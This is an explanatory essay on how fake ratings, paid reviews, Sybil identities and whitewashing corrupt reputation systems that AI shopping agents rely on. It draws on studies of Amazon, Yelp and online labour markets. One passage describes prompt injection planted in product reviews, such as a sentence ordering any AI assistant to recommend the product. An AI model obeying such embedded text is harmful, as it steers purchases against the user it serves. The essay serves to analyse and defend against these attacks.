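# Reputation systems as attack surfaces when AI agents rely on ratings

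## How ratings work as evidence

A reputation system collects reports about past dealings and publishes them so that strangers can decide whom to trust. Examples include eBay's seller feedback, Amazon's stars and the scores that Uber passengers give drivers. People who profit from high scores have long falsified them. Until recently the readers were mainly human, but now they include AI agents, which are language models with tools that choose and act for a user, for example by buying a product or installing software. When an agent compares two unfamiliar sellers, it often has little to go on besides what earlier customers reported. How much those reports prove depends on who left them and why, including whether somebody paid for them.

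### What the system publishes and what an agent reads

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) starts from the problem that strangers have no shared past to judge each other by and no shared future to protect, so they can gain by cheating once and disappearing. A reputation system provides a substitute for both. A buyer who will never deal with a seller again still leaves a report for later buyers, which gives the seller a reason to behave well today. Without such reports, buyers offer only a cautious price, honest sellers refuse it and leave, and the worst sellers remain, which is the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described. False ratings therefore make scores less informative to buyers and weaken sellers' incentive to behave well.

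A reputation system uses a rule to combine many ratings into a single number, called an aggregate score. In 2000, eBay let each party rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and showed the running total, while Amazon showed an average. The choice of rule can change which seller ranks higher. A seller with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives beats one with 500 positives and no negatives on eBay's total, 900 to 500, but loses on the share of positives, 91% to 100%. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that an aggregate score doesn't show whether the feedback came from small sales or how reputable the raters were. Many sites also show a popularity count next to the score. This is a tally of use or approval, such as downloads, sales or stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and readers take it as a sign of quality.

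An agent often receives these signals as plain text. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave shopping agents a stripped-down version of the page's code that covered only what a browser window would show and included no images. In this input, a star average, a search rank and a "best seller" badge are all short strings, and the format doesn't show which ones the shop computed and which the seller wrote.

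Agents gain little by also reading the reviews. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) sampled reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao and found that only about 20% of the text, by length, concerned concrete product attributes. They then added a sentence of generic praise to the end of some reviews of the product a model had ranked last. The more reviews they changed, the higher the product rose in the ranking, even though the added sentences contained no new facts about it.

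Some agents can get ratings without visiting the shop's page. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation describes how merchants send ChatGPT a regularly refreshed file of product data, and it lists reviews and "performance signals" among the recommended fields that improve ranking. Lengow, a company that prepares such files for merchants, lists a star rating, a review count and a store rating among the current fields and has dropped the field for raw review data. commercetools' *Performance and compliance*, a guide for merchants who use that company's shop software, lets them calculate a popularity score from sales or average rating, using their own business logic. The merchant that a score describes may therefore also supply it. The weight OpenAI gives these fields is unknown, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land.

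### What an attacker wants

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts attacks mostly by their aim. An attacker may promote itself by adding false praise to its own record, or slander a rival by adding false complaints to the rival's. It may also whitewash its record by abandoning a damaged identity and returning under a new one. The survey also covers attacks that combine these methods and attacks that stop the system from producing scores at all.

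The most effective attack depends on which feedback the system counts. A designer can prevent slander by ignoring complaints, but then honest buyers cannot contradict a seller who promotes itself. A system that counts only complaints invites whitewashing, because a newcomer's empty record looks the same as a veteran's spotless one. Systems that count both must decide how much weight to give complaints. If a few complaints sharply lower a score, a small group can ruin an honest rival, and if they don't, a bad seller can keep trading for longer. Resnick and colleagues reported a game theory result on whitewashing. Where users can easily change names, buyers should distrust every newcomer until it has paid an entry fee or accepted worse prices, and honest newcomers bear these costs too.

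Promotion and slander are usually done with fake reviews, which are reviews or ratings that do not report a reviewer's honest experience. They may be invented, bought or written by the seller, and they are readily available for sale.

### What a rating proves

Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. For a single record, the corresponding measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if a claim is true than if it is false.

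Suppose a good seller gets positive ratings 70% of the time and a bad one 40%, and a seller's record shows eight positives in ten. Each positive is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as probable from a good seller as from a bad one, and each negative is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times as probable. If the ratings are independent of one another, the ratios multiply:

1.75⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 22

A good seller would get exactly eight positive ratings in ten about 23% of the time, and a bad one about 1% of the time, so the record favours "good" by about 22 to 1. The probability that the seller is good also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. A buyer who starts out thinking that one seller in five is good has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 22 gives 5.5 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

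Now let the bad seller buy half of its ratings. The bought ones are all positive and the honest ones are positive 40% of the time, so its overall rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as the good seller's. The page still shows eight in ten. But the likelihood ratio is now 1, and a buyer who knows what bad sellers do should be exactly as doubtful after reading the score as before. Smaller purchases already do most of the damage:

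| Share of its ratings that the bad seller buys | Its rate of positives | Likelihood ratio of eight positives in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 22 |
| 10% | 46% | 9 |
| 25% | 55% | 3 |
| 50% | 70% | 1 |

More ratings don't fix this. If every rating were honest, eighty positives in a hundred would favour "good" by more than twenty trillion to one. If bad sellers buy half of their ratings, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the same record favours neither conclusion. The strength of a record therefore depends on how a bad seller would have obtained the same one, which the record doesn't show. Even a suspicion that ratings were bought limits how much any run of positives can prove.

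### How well honest ratings track quality

The 70% and the 40% are invented figures. Real ratings may separate good from bad less well even when nobody cheats.

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) is the best-known comparison of ratings with expert tests. It compares average Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing magazine. The product with the higher average did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, according to *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), a release from de Langhe's university, CU Boulder. That is a likelihood ratio of 57/43, or about 1.3. The figure covers pairs with any difference in rating, so a wide gap may well be stronger evidence. The averages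 did not predict resale prices either. The Fiscal Times put the data at 344,157 ratings, about 270 per product, but de Langhe and colleagues found that many of the averages were based on too few ratings. Shoppers relied heavily on the average, and just as heavily when it was based on few ratings.

Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the weak correlation with Consumer Reports. Its meaning is more contested. In a commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, the marketing scholar Simonson called the conclusions overstated, arguing that reviews often help buyers a great deal in estimating quality and that only a small minority of buyers consult Consumer Reports. Simonson also asked whether objective performance matters. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Star wars*, answered that it does. Both sides have a point, depending on the purchase. Somebody choosing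 a scarf may mostly want to know whether other buyers liked it, and ratings measure that directly. But a smoke alarm has to work, as does software that an agent installs, and 57% is a poor figure for those purchases.

Ratings can rise or fall with price. De Langhe and colleagues found that, among products with the same test score, expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings. By contrast, CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes six studies in which Ying Zeng and co-authors found that people rated higher-priced goods, such as power banks and projectors, more harshly, and that readers failed to correct for this. The model in Carnehl, Stenzel and Schmidt's *Pricing for the Stars* (2022) can accommodate both results. A higher price lowers ratings by giving buyers worse value for money, but it also raises them by leaving only buyers who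 have a strong taste for the product, and either effect can be larger. A seller can therefore change its score without fake reviews by changing its price.

Raters are unrepresentative of customers in other ways too. *Harvesting Ratings*, a model of price competition between an established seller and a newcomer, draws on evidence that buyers are more likely to leave a rating after an extreme outcome. Resnick and colleagues observed that eBay buyers tried negotiation before they complained and feared a bad rating in return, so moderate discontent did not show up in the ratings. Half of all reviews on Amazon and Yelp give the top mark, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to extract information from on-line reviews* (2021), so a top mark does little to distinguish the excellent from the adequate.

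Scores can also drift upward. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) followed a large online labour market in which employers rate freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Better work could explain that, so they looked for measures of satisfaction less prone to inflation, including written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, applied it to later reviews, and attributed more than half of the rise to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

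The other was private feedback, which the platform collected for ten months and promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers said in private that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. The platform then began to publish the private scores in batches that hid who had given which. The scores began to rise at once, with little change in the written comments. Since freelancers could not trace a low score to its author, fear of retaliation is a weak explanation, and Filippas and colleagues concluded that raters did not want to hurt the person they were rating. Four other marketplaces, one of them for home rentals, showed a similar rise. The pattern seems to differ in retail, where a shopper who criticizes a product has no particular person to feel sorry for. Earlier work that they cite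 found that Amazon reviews grew more negative over time.

Inflated scores still carry some information. On the labour market, 95.7% of the employers who would definitely rehire gave a public score above 4.75, compared with 15.7% of those who definitely would not, a likelihood ratio of about 6. A one-star rating is much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, because 29.1% of the employers who definitely would not rehire gave one and practically none of the satisfied employers did. In a market like that, rare bad ratings provide most of the information, so bought praise is hard to tell from ordinary praise and a false complaint does a great deal of harm.

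### From a false score to a steered agent

An agent with nothing better to go on should still use ratings. The case for worrying about it rests on three premises:

1. Those who gain from a score can falsify it cheaply.
2. Agents give scores great weight.
3. Little stands between the score and the act.

If all of them hold, whoever falsifies the score steers the agent. Each is a matter of degree, and each could turn out false.

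The premise that manipulation is cheap fails on any platform where moving a score far enough to change a choice costs more than the extra sales bring in. That could happen if every rating had to come from a verified interaction, with proof that the rater really bought from or dealt with the party rated, and if new identities were scarce. The premise would also fail if platforms removed most false ratings before anyone read them. If every seller cheated, the premise would still hold but the conclusion would change. When good and bad sellers in the example above both buy half of their ratings, eight positives in ten favour "good" by only 1.2 to 1, so nobody gains much of an advantage and the agent has little basis for choosing between them.

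Cherep and colleagues found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models available in 2025. In people, the increase was 5 points and not statistically significant. Giving ratings heavy weight is not necessarily a mistake, because an honest record can justify it. The premise would be false if agents' choices followed the likelihood ratio. Such agents would discount a score on a site where anyone can post, and a changed score would hardly affect their choices when they had independent test results.

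Products differ in the checks they place between a rating and an agent's action. According to OpenAI's documentation, a purchase completes only after the customer clicks "Buy", so the premise that agents act on ratings unchecked appears false there. It would still hold in practice if customers approve whatever ChatGPT shows them, and a customer who sees only the chosen product can't compare it with the alternatives. An agent that installs software unprompted lacks even this approval step. Refuting the premise would require evidence that people reject a fair share of poorly founded picks, or that spending caps and easy refunds limit the loss from a wrong choice.

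## Fake reviews and what they do to buyers

Whether a review is fake depends on how it came about, so a fake review can happen to be accurate. Honest reviews can also be wrong. For example, buyers who rate premium brands too generously are biased, but a bad enough experience would still have lowered their rating.

Incentivised reviews are harder to classify, because the seller gives something away in return for them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) distinguishes them from fake reviews by the terms of the deal. An incentivised reviewer gets the free or discounted product whatever the rating, and usually discloses the gift. Amazon has run such schemes itself, including Vine. A fake reviewer gets a refund only after posting a five-star review, and doesn't disclose it. Some of these reviewers may like the product, but later buyers learn nothing from their ratings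 because they would have posted five stars even if they didn't.

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which a review contains text meant for a language model to obey, such as a sentence ordering any AI assistant to recommend the product. It can work even in a one-star review, and it has no effect on human shoppers. A model that ignored every instruction it found on a web page would be safe from prompt injection, but would still treat a fake review as a customer's opinion.

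### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

He and colleagues sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and collected about 1,500 products that were buying reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, and they soon reappeared. A typical deal went like this:

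1. The seller posts a photo of the product and asks for reviewers. It accepts only people in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews.
2. In private messages, the seller gives the reviewer search terms instead of a link, to avoid detection by Amazon.
3. The reviewer finds the product and pays for it, so Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".
4. About ten days later the reviewer posts five stars, preferably with a long text and photos. Many reviewers have never used the product or even opened it.
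5. The seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually with the tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products it adds a commission, on average $6.24.

The seller gets much of the refund back, because Amazon passes on the proceeds of the sale. Take a $25 product that costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon charges 8%. Tax and fees come to about $4.40, so the review costs the seller about $19.40 including the product. A genuine sale earns $8, and the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. More generally, if λ is the share of the price left after production costs, the number of extra sales needed is

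(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

A better product that sells for the same $25 but costs $20 to make needs 8.1 extra sales. At equal prices, cheating therefore pays off sooner for the product that was cheaper to make, which will often be the worse one. The calculation leaves out the risk that Amazon bans the seller. He and colleagues expected few false complaints about rivals on Amazon because the attacker would have to pay the rival's full price and other competitors would pick up many of the lost sales.

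Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, although a few long ones brought the mean to 23 days. New reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at the peak. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the products kept most of their gain in search ranking for at least two months after the campaign. Unit sales rose from about 16 a week to 20. Some of that increase may have come from price cuts and advertising, which many sellers began at the same time.

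To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers around then and gained almost no reviews from it. The products' sales rank, in which a lower number means more sales, worsened by about 22%, while products whose campaigns fell at other times improved by about 16%. The comparison group was small and its products were older, a difference He and colleagues tried to correct by matching. When they reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference in sales rank disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely.

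The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews hurt buyers, though there is a respectable argument that they need not. Dellarocas showed in a 2006 model that good sellers may buy the most fake reviews, since they gain the most from being noticed, and the ratings then become more informative. New sellers in particular need some way to get started. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?*, which summarizes an earlier draft of the study, reports that the share of one-star reviews rose from about 8.5% when a campaign ended to more than 13% seven weeks later. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when they began buying reviews, the share passed 20%. Some of those one-star reviewers may have been trying to lower a rating they thought inflated, but that too suggests they felt misled.

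### Which sellers cheat

People can post reviews on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, without buying anything. In *Fake It till you make it*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter marked as suspicious to stand in for fakes. A restaurant was more likely to cheat when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Negative fakes, which He and colleagues thought were too expensive on Amazon, were more common for restaurants facing more competition. The filter makes mistakes, but Luca and Zervas got similar results for businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fakes.

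In 2014, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, which required a booking. They expected independent hotels with small owners to gain most from fake reviews, and the differences between the two sites were consistent with that. The method wouldn't work on Amazon, because the bought reviews there also come from verified purchases.

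When the Amazon sellers' products first appeared in the Facebook groups, they averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only 14% were below four stars. Most had been on sale for months. But their sales had been falling for several weeks, and earlier campaigns may already have raised their ratings.

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) tries to separate fake reviews from genuine ones. It flags reviewers who gave five stars to several products that bought reviews, and estimates that they wrote 47% of an average manipulator's five-star reviews. Judging by the remaining reviews, genuine customers give five stars to a manipulator's product about 41% of the time and to an honest seller's product 64% of the time. If every rating were genuine, eight five-star ratings out of ten would favour an honest seller over a manipulator by about 13 to 1. With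 47% of the manipulator's five-star reviews bought, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1, so the score loses most of its value as evidence. These ratios are rough because they treat every seller as average.

### What shoppers choose when the reviews are fake

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on how fake reviews change what shoppers choose. Sales data can't show what the same shoppers would have bought without the fakes. In February 2020 the researchers asked 10,000 British adults to choose headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on a site resembling Amazon. Each shopper saw five products at the same price. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but the site didn't show these ratings. Some participants received the product they picked,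 so they had a reason to choose well.

The control group saw genuine reviews and ratings that broadly matched the tests. The other groups saw the "Don't Buy" product rated 4.8 stars, up from between 2.9 and 3.8 depending on the category. Several of these groups also saw fake written reviews of it, an endorsement in the style of "Amazon's Choice", or a banner warning about fakes.

| What shoppers saw for the worst product | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product |
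|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake text | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and sloppy fake text | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated stars, fake text and endorsement | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning banner | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Inflated stars and fake review text together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. The site sorted products by rating, so the stars also moved the product up the page, and its higher position may explain some of their effect.

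The sloppy fake reviews worked almost as well as the more careful ones. Some praised a face cream on a page selling something else, and in others the reviewer admitted to being offered money. People either didn't read these reviews or didn't care about the flaws.

To estimate how much the bad choices cost shoppers, Akesson and colleagues showed another 1,000 people the test results and asked what each product was worth to them. The best headphones were worth about £26 on average and the worst £6.50. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. The warning banner recovered about 44% of the loss in the group that also saw the endorsement, though it moved people to mediocre products rather than the best one. Shoppers who said they distrusted reviews were less affected, but frequent Amazon users were more affected, so experience doesn't seem to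 protect people.

The 12 cents is probably at the high end for ordinary shopping, because in the study one product in every set of five was bad and had heavily faked reviews, everyone had to choose a product, and prices didn't indicate quality.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can also hurt shoppers who don't believe them. A shopper who knows that some ratings are bought, but not which ones, will discount all of them and may pass over a good product. Gandhi and colleagues call this effect "mistrust" and the direct effect of a false rating "misinformation."

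In a simple version of their model, an honest rating R equals the product's quality. A shopper who suspects cheating expects

quality = P(fake | R) × (quality if fake) + (1 − P(fake | R)) × R

Suppose a rating indicates a quality of 0.8 when the reviews are honest, but products that reach it with bought reviews have an average quality of 0.5. A shopper who thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews expects a quality of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. That estimate is 0.12 too low if the reviews are honest and, on average, 0.18 too high if they were bought.

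To find out how suspicious people are, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people Amazon product pages in 2023 and paid them to guess which products had bought reviews. On average, participants put the probability at 42% for products that had and 39% for products that hadn't. Participants earned one cent for each percentage point they assigned to the correct answer, so someone who thought cheating was 60% likely would earn the most, on average, by answering 100%. The averages therefore may not reflect what participants believed, but this flaw doesn't explain why the two are so close, since anyone who could tell the products apart would have earned more by doing so.

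Shoppers relied on poor cues. They suspected highly rated products most, at 44% to 50%, although many good products have high ratings. They paid almost no attention to the number of reviews, which UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes as one of the best signs that a rating is credible. In the 2024 data, the median manipulator had 77 reviews and the median close competitor had 274. Shoppers also often took sponsored placement or a high price as a sign of quality, though both are known to be poor guides.

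Gandhi and colleagues then combined these beliefs with Amazon sales data in a model of demand, and simulated the market with and without each problem while letting sellers change their prices. Compared with a market that has neither fakes nor suspicion, the 2024 draft gives these results:

| Simulated market | Buyers' welfare | Manipulators' unit sales | Honest sellers' unit sales | Amazon's revenue |
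|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, but buyers trust ratings | −0.79% | +28% | −3% | +0.7% |
| No fakes, but buyers stay suspicious | +0.15% | −3% | −2% | −1.7% |
| Fakes and suspicion | −0.68% | +25% | −4% | −1.0% |

Nearly all of the harm to buyers comes from misinformation. Suspicion also leads to mistakes, but they are mostly small, and it makes sellers compete harder on price because a good rating no longer sets them apart. The losses are far below 12 cents per dollar, partly because they are averaged over a market in which most sales are of honest products. They are also less certain than they appear in the table, since the same draft gives the average loss per buyer as $0.24 in one place and $0.15 in another.

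The 2024 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, is also inconsistent about Amazon. According to the text, fake reviews slightly raise Amazon's revenue, but the simulation results show a fall of about 1%. The 2025 revision concludes that fake reviews harm the platform. Either way, Amazon has only a weak incentive to police them. In the 2024 simulations, if Amazon quietly removed every fake review and buyers stayed as suspicious as before, its revenue would fall by a further 0.8%. Amazon would do better to persuade buyers that fake reviews are rare.

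### Telling fakes from their text

Reading the reviews didn't help people tell manipulators from honest products. In a follow-up by Gandhi and colleagues with 100 people, participants opened the reviews 86% of the time, but they estimated the chance of cheating at 35.2% for manipulators and 34.8% for honest products.

In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Hollenbeck says that many machine-learning methods trained on review text don't detect fake reviews well, because paid reviewers have a strong incentive to sound authentic. The clues also differ from site to site. He and colleagues found that the reviews Amazon deleted were longer and had more photos than the ones it kept, whereas on Yelp longer reviews were less likely to be filtered. Patterns in who reviews which products give better clues than the wording.

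Language models have made fake reviews easier to write. How much that matters depends on what else the reviewer has to do. In the $25 example above, all $19.40 goes to the product, tax and fees, so free text saves an Amazon seller next to nothing. On a site where anyone can post, writing is a large part of the work, and a model can do it in any style and quantity. He and colleagues noted that filters were more likely to catch cheap foreign writers with limited English, and a model removes that handicap. Judging by the face-cream reviews, fakes hardly needed a model to fool people. The fakes in Gandhi and colleagues' follow-up dated from 2019 and 2020, before such tools were in wide use, and people already did little better than chance at spotting them.

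Models now read reviews too, and at least one widely used system seems to give fake ones too much weight. Since August 2023 Amazon has shown an AI summary above the reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) report in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that the software first picks out the themes reviewers mention most, then measures sentiment only in the reviews that mention them. Unlike a star average, which counts every review equally, the summary favours reviews that resemble one another. Fakes resemble one another because people inventing an experience tend to fall back on general merits. Fakes are also longer, so each one touches on more themes.

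Zhai and Ching found that products more likely to have fake reviews got more positive summaries than other products with similar ratings. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, where fakes cost more to buy, which supports their explanation that fake reviews caused it. After the summaries were introduced, the sales ranks of products likely to have fakes improved by around 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon itself, which hardly ever have fakes, worsened by around 10%. The evidence on sales is weaker, since other things may have changed for these sellers at the same time. An agent that reads the summary to save effort may get a more distorted picture of a product than one that uses the star ratings.

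### How many reviews are fake

Published figures for the share of reviews that are fake or suspect range from under 10% to over 40%. Yelp and Tripadvisor remove up to 9% of submitted reviews in a typical year. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp's filter had caught about 16% of restaurant reviews. Industry estimates for all online reviews are around 30%, and Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed 42% as fake or unreliable, though many of those may be unreliable without being fake.

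The platforms' numbers count the reviews they caught, so they can rise because there are more fakes or because the filter got better. The same removal rate can also leave very different shares of fake reviews on a site. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reviews and reports removing 90, or 9%. If all 90 were fake and the filter catches nine fakes in ten, there were 100 fakes, and 10 of the 910 reviews still showing are fake, or about 1%. But if 30 of the 90 were honest and the filter catches only three fakes in ten, there were 200 fakes, and 140 are still showing, or about 15% of the remaining reviews.

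Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. It eventually removed about 43% of those on the products that He and colleagues followed, and it seems to have chosen them fairly well. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six days.

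## Sybil attacks and cheap identities

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that the system counts as separate people. A seller could post a hundred reviews from a hundred accounts without recruiting anybody, whereas the reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook were real people with their own accounts.

Sybil attacks and paid reviews may produce similar ratings, but they need different remedies. A perfect check that every account belonged to a different person would end Sybil attacks but wouldn't remove reviews bought from real people through Facebook. Paid reviewers also want something for every review, whereas one false identity can rate many products. If an account costs $5 to set up and rates 100 products, it adds 5 cents to the cost of each rating.

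Sybil identities mislead because the evidence from separate ratings adds up only if the ratings are independent. In the earlier example of a good and a bad seller, a positive rating was 1.75 times as likely for the good seller, so ten independent positive ratings would favour "good" by about 270 to 1. If one honest buyer posts the same opinion from ten accounts, the ten ratings together favour "good" by only 1.75 to 1, and if the seller posts them, they provide no evidence of quality.

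### Why it is hard to count strangers

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term to describe an attack on peer-to-peer networks, where ordinary computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network protects a file from untrustworthy computers by keeping copies on several machines, but this doesn't help if they are all one machine under different names. An average of ratings has the same weakness if one rater can submit ratings under many names.

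Douceur separates an entity, such as a machine or a person, from the identities it presents to others. A participant who wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities can ask a trusted authority, run a test, or take the word of other participants. Douceur's argument concerns what happens without the authority:

1. Two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's resources can hold 1,000 identities.
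2. Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker passes it under one name, then uses the same computer to pass it under the next, and can go on without limit.
3. Vouching doesn't help much. If participants accept any newcomer for whom ten accepted identities vouch, an attacker who gets ten identities in can vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. Participants who rely on one another's vouching must also coordinate when they test. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten vouchers. An attacker with only enough resources for one identity can show a different one to each group of ten in turn, and end up with 100.

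Tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, if they test all identities simultaneously, and if each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system, and they still look unrealistic when some participants have a phone and others have a data centre.

In the first step of the argument, identities have a price, but an attack may still cost more than a false score brings in. The second step applies only to resources that an attacker can reuse. An attacker can use the same computing power for the next puzzle as soon as the last one is solved, but a fee is gone once paid. If each account costs $5, the attacker must pay for every one, however slowly they open them.

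The alternative is an authority that gives each entity one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but adds that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each entity gets only one. In practice, the authority must check manually or in person, and must also find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities. A rating site that asks for a phone number or a payment card similarly depends on how hard phone companies and banks make it to get a second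 one.

### Whitewashing and the cost of being new

A whitewasher also exploits cheap identities, but uses them one after another. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this harms everyone else. Players in their model meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each player can see everything the other has done under its current name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

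If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, gain a point and return as a newcomer. Everyone could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating for good after the first offence, but then one accidental offence would end all cooperation, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

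A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate while veterans cheat them some of the time, which makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. The dues have to cancel the one-point gain from cheating. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, a veteran must cheat a newcomer with probability

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of the players leaves each round (α = 0.1), the average player stays for ten rounds and q is about 58%. Each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer is 2 points worse off and the veteran 1 point better off, a net loss of 1 point. Averaged over all players, the loss is α/(2 − α), or about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. The loss rises to 14% if a quarter of the players leaves each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium does substantially better.

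Newcomers bear the 5% loss before they have earned anything. On eBay, a seller might make a new buyer wait for a cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that an impostor had deceived. The group began checking that members really were such parents, and the suspicion deterred some newcomers. A market consisting mostly of newly launched AI agents would have a high α, and so a large loss.

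Dues deter a seller from starting again with a new account, but they don't necessarily deter a Sybil attacker, because an account that exists only to post ratings doesn't need anyone to trade with it. To make such accounts less useful, the system would have to discount ratings from all new accounts, including those of honest newcomers.

Entry fees replace these dues with an open payment. A fee wastes nothing in itself, because it only moves money from one party to another, but the same fee is a greater burden for some people than for others. Suppose a poor player minds losing a dollar 100 times as much as a wealthy one. If a fee is equivalent to losing 1 point for the wealthy player, roughly the least that would deter cheating, it is equivalent to losing 100 for the poor player. With α at a tenth, the poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points over its whole stay, so it never joins.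 A fee low enough for the poor player to join wouldn't deter the wealthy one from cheating. In a rating system, the sellers who gain most from a false score are in the wealthy player's position.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community, without learning which one it is. They compare the procedure to an envelope lined with carbon paper:

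1. The user writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't asked before, then signs the outside without opening the envelope. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
3. The user takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the pseudonym is the only one of its kind they have in that community.

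Encryption can do the same job online. The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym that appears just after it signs an envelope, so users should wait a random length of time before using theirs. Players can then trust newcomers who have such an identifier and distrust anyone who doesn't, which in the model restores full cooperation without shutting out the poor. But the method depends on an authority that can tell people apart, so Douceur's argument still applies.

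### Why a better formula is not enough

When identities are free and no authority checks them, a large class of reputation formulas cannot detect the false ones from the pattern of ratings. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no function in this class, the non-trivial symmetric reputation functions, is Sybil-proof.

A reputation function calculates scores from a trust graph, a network whose links record how much one participant trusts another. Here, a function is Sybil-proof if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with a participant who ranked above them. "Non-trivial" rules out functions such as the one that gives everybody the same score. Tang (2008) observed in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* that nobody can manipulate that function, but it adds nothing of value.

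A small graph that Tang uses for another purpose is enough to show the idea of the proof. Trader A has bought from B and C and trusts both. B trusts C, and C trusts A. C has two endorsements and the others have one each, so suppose the function ranks C first. B now invents three identities, A′, B′ and C′, and links them in the same way:

- Real traders: A → B, A → C, B → C, C → A
- B's inventions: A′ → B′, A′ → C′, B′ → C′, C′ → A′

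The two halves have the same shape, so a function that depends only on shape must give C′ the same score as C, the top trader. B therefore controls an identity tied for first place, even though no real trader has endorsed C′. If B made nine copies, it would control nine of the ten identities tied for first, and a buyer who chose among them at random would pick one of B's 90% of the time.

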